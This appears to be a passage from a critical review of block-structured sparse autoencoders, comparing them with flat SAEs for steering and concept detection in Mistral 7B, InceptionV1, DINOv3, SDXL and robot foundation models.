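|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Remove the chosen block's subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Remove the next-best block's subspace | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Remove a random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Prompt with an unrelated noun | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Add the chosen block's vector | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Add the chosen block's vector at double strength | 78.7% | 80.1% |
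| Add a random vector at double strength | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed part had almost no effect, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result. The vectors also worked in sentences that called for a different kind of word. For example, the weekday vector raised the probability of weekday names from 0.1% to 43.4% in sentences that called for a month.

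Both edits also leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this because replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction mixes the effect of an edit with that of reconstruction error. They also recommend checking for unwanted effects elsewhere. Dalili and Mahdavi measured only the probabilities of month and weekday names, so their results don't show whether the edits damaged the model's other predictions.

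These experiments show that the blocks represent the general concepts of a month and a weekday, but they don't test whether the blocks arrange individual months or weekdays in a ring. If the months lay evenly around a ring centred at zero, their average would be zero, and so would the steering vector. The vector must therefore be what the months have in common, which is a single direction that one flat latent could also represent. Testing for a ring would require moving an activation from one month's position in the block to another's and checking whether the model then names the new month, as Engels and colleagues did with circles they fitted themselves.

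The experiments also lack a comparison with flat latents or with a steering vector made without an autoencoder. The simplest such vector is the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for controlling a model's output language in which this vector scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart 42.3, although the two used different layers. Beating random vectors is therefore a weak test of a steering method.

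Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and Dalili and Mahdavi tested nothing larger. How well SASA's results carry over to current language models is unknown.

### Curve detectors in one block

The curve detectors in the vision model InceptionV1 are a better-understood example. Each neuron responds to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Together the neurons cover most of the circle, and the equally narrow latents of a flat SAE fill most of the remaining gaps.

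Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian block autoencoder on the same network and tested it on synthetic curves rotated through 360 degrees. One block of 16 directions stayed active at every orientation, and its output traced a single closed loop.

The loop is a circle with higher harmonics added, like the ring of months that Karkada and colleagues derived. Its first three harmonics, which go round once, twice and three times as a curve turns through 360 degrees, account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic has the same value when a curve is turned by 180 degrees, which might explain why some curve neurons in InceptionV1 respond at two opposite orientations.

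Any closed loop can be described by harmonics, so Fel and colleagues checked that the higher ones weren't noise. They fed the block an artificial input with only the first harmonic plus random noise. The second and third harmonics then each carried 0.04% of the variance, so the higher harmonics in the real data come from the network.

But the check doesn't show that the network uses the whole loop as one feature. A set of neurons with identical narrow responses, spaced evenly around the circle, would produce a similar series of harmonics, each weaker than the last. As with the seven weekdays, both descriptions can fit the same activity. The network's own neurons also divide up the orientations in this way, and later layers take their input from those neurons. Fel and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the many SAE latents an artefact of the method and not a property of the network.

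The block also leaves out some detail, capturing the overall circle better than the finer structure that makes the individual detectors narrow. In the network's raw response to the curves, the first harmonic accounts for only 44% of the variance, the second for 26% and the third for 17%.

### Objects, light and pretzels

For the newer vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues tested how well a single block or flat latent could detect each of the thousand object classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used the best block and the best flat latent for each class. At every active budget, blocks had higher F1 scores, which reflect both missed detections and false alarms, and the gap widened as blocks grew.

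Larger blocks had an advantage in this test besides their geometry. For each class, Fel and colleagues used the image labels to fit the most useful direction within a block, whereas a flat latent has only one direction. A block of four is therefore closer to a small classifier with four inputs. A fairer comparison would have let the classifier combine four flat latents.

They also trained classifiers on all of an autoencoder's outputs together. For classifying images, the outputs worked better than DINOv3's raw activations. For dividing an image into labelled regions and estimating depth, they did nearly as well as the raw activations.

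Blocks also gave smoother maps of where a concept appears in an image. With 64 active units, maps from blocks of four were about five times as smooth as maps from flat latents. Smoother maps are useful to people inspecting them, but part of the difference again comes from counting a whole block as one unit. If one latent responds to a rabbit's ears and another to its face, each latent's map has an edge where the ears meet the face, but the map of a block that responds to both does not.

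Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models under a moving simulated sun and searched for blocks whose output followed the light. For every object, one block's strength tracked the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun, and another tracked the amount of shadow. This identifies the two concepts convincingly because the true lighting is known. However, strength is a single number, so a flat latent could in principle also track brightness, and Fel and colleagues don't show that a flat SAE splits brightness across several latents.

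They used SDXL, a model that generates images from text, to test steering within a block. They prompted it for a pretzel and held the output of a "pretzel" block at a chosen position during four steps of generation. Different positions produced pretzels with different twists and braids. For hats and cups of coffee, they fitted a grid to the positions that the block normally takes and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring images looked alike, and Fel and colleagues point to changes in a hat's brim or a coffee's milk pattern from one image to the next.

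Moving within a block offers a kind of control that scaling one latent does not. But the evidence is a set of selected images, with no score for quality or smoothness and no direct comparison with combinations of flat latents. The axes of the grid also have no clear meaning, so a user can browse different pretzels but can't request a specific change, such as a tighter twist.

Some researchers are trying to make the blocks more consistent. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in the images to guide training, and one of the resulting groups responds to baseball gloves across different photographs.

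### Robot models with a stronger baseline

The most careful comparison of blocks and latents is in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, which covers models that turn camera images, an instruction and the robot's own state into movements. Earlier SAEs for such models either averaged all the activations from each moment or were trained on small samples. The researchers kept every token's activation separate and used about 52 million of them, from 45,344 recorded robot episodes.

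They compared a block autoencoder, with three directions per block and 21 blocks active at a time, to a flat SAE with 63 active latents. Both had the same total number of directions and used the same training code, and the flat SAE's latents could take negative values. Unlike the GPT-2 comparison, this therefore isolates the effect of grouping directions.

Switching off one block changed the robot's predicted movement more than switching off one latent. One block also predicted variables such as the gripper's position better than one latent. Both results are unsurprising, since a block has three numbers to remove or predict from and a latent has only one.

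The steering tests are more informative. Two objects stood at opposite ends of a table, and the researchers tried to make the robot reach for the one it hadn't been told to pick up. They first replaced whole activations with those from the opposite instruction or scene, which redirected the robot. They then searched for a small set of blocks or latents that reproduced at least 75% of this effect, and tested the set on new scenes. The results table gives averages over 52 such tests.

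| What the edit changed | Blocks used (directions) | Effect reproduced with blocks | Latents used | Effect reproduced with latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the robot looks for | 2.2 (6.5) | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Where it sees each object | 20.4 (61.2) | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Where the arm should go | 1.0 (3.0) | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer units in the first two tests, but latents needed fewer directions in all three. Latents also transferred better to new scenes when the edit changed what the robot saw. For the arm's target, one latent did almost as well as one block, which uses two more directions.

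The researchers then tested the first kind of edit on a real robot. They told it to put one object in a basket and edited the activation at the object's name so that it would choose another. In 60 trials per method, the robot put the substituted object in the basket 93.3% of the time when they edited blocks and 75.0% when they edited latents. The edits used a similar number of units, averaging 2.3 blocks or 2.5 latents.

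Blocks did better than latents for all three pairs of objects in both directions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But six of the 15 failures with latents came from a single case, which tried to turn a request for a towel into one for a mouse. Each case used one fixed set of latents, so a poor choice by the search could affect all ten trials in that case. The block edits also changed about seven directions, while the latent edits changed only two or three. Testing edits with seven latents would show how much of the gap comes from grouping and how much from changing more directions.

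A block's shape isn't always evidence for treating it as one feature. One block for the gripper forms an X that reflects both how far the gripper is open and which side of it the image shows. The flat SAE used one latent for each side. Two latents with clear meanings may describe that X as fairly as one block does.

In a final experiment, the researchers used a block to choose training data. The block was active at 56 of 81 moments when the robot recovered from a failed grasp, and at none of 25 successful grasps. They used it to find similar moments in the training recordings, then retrained the robot model so that it did not learn from the movements around those moments, about 1.4% of the total.

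Afterwards, the robot took longer to reopen the gripper when someone closed it too early. The average delay rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds in the paper's table, which covers 15 trials per method, and from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds in its text, which describes five trials. The robot still completed all 20 ordinary tasks. Other ways of choosing the data, including one that estimated each example's influence on the behaviour, raised the delay to at most 5.7 seconds.

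The experiment shows that an autoencoder trained on robot activations can pick out training data that matters for one behaviour. It doesn't show that this requires a block, because the researchers didn't try selecting data with flat latents. Several latents in their flat SAE covered parts of the same shape, and selecting every moment when any of them was active might have worked as well.
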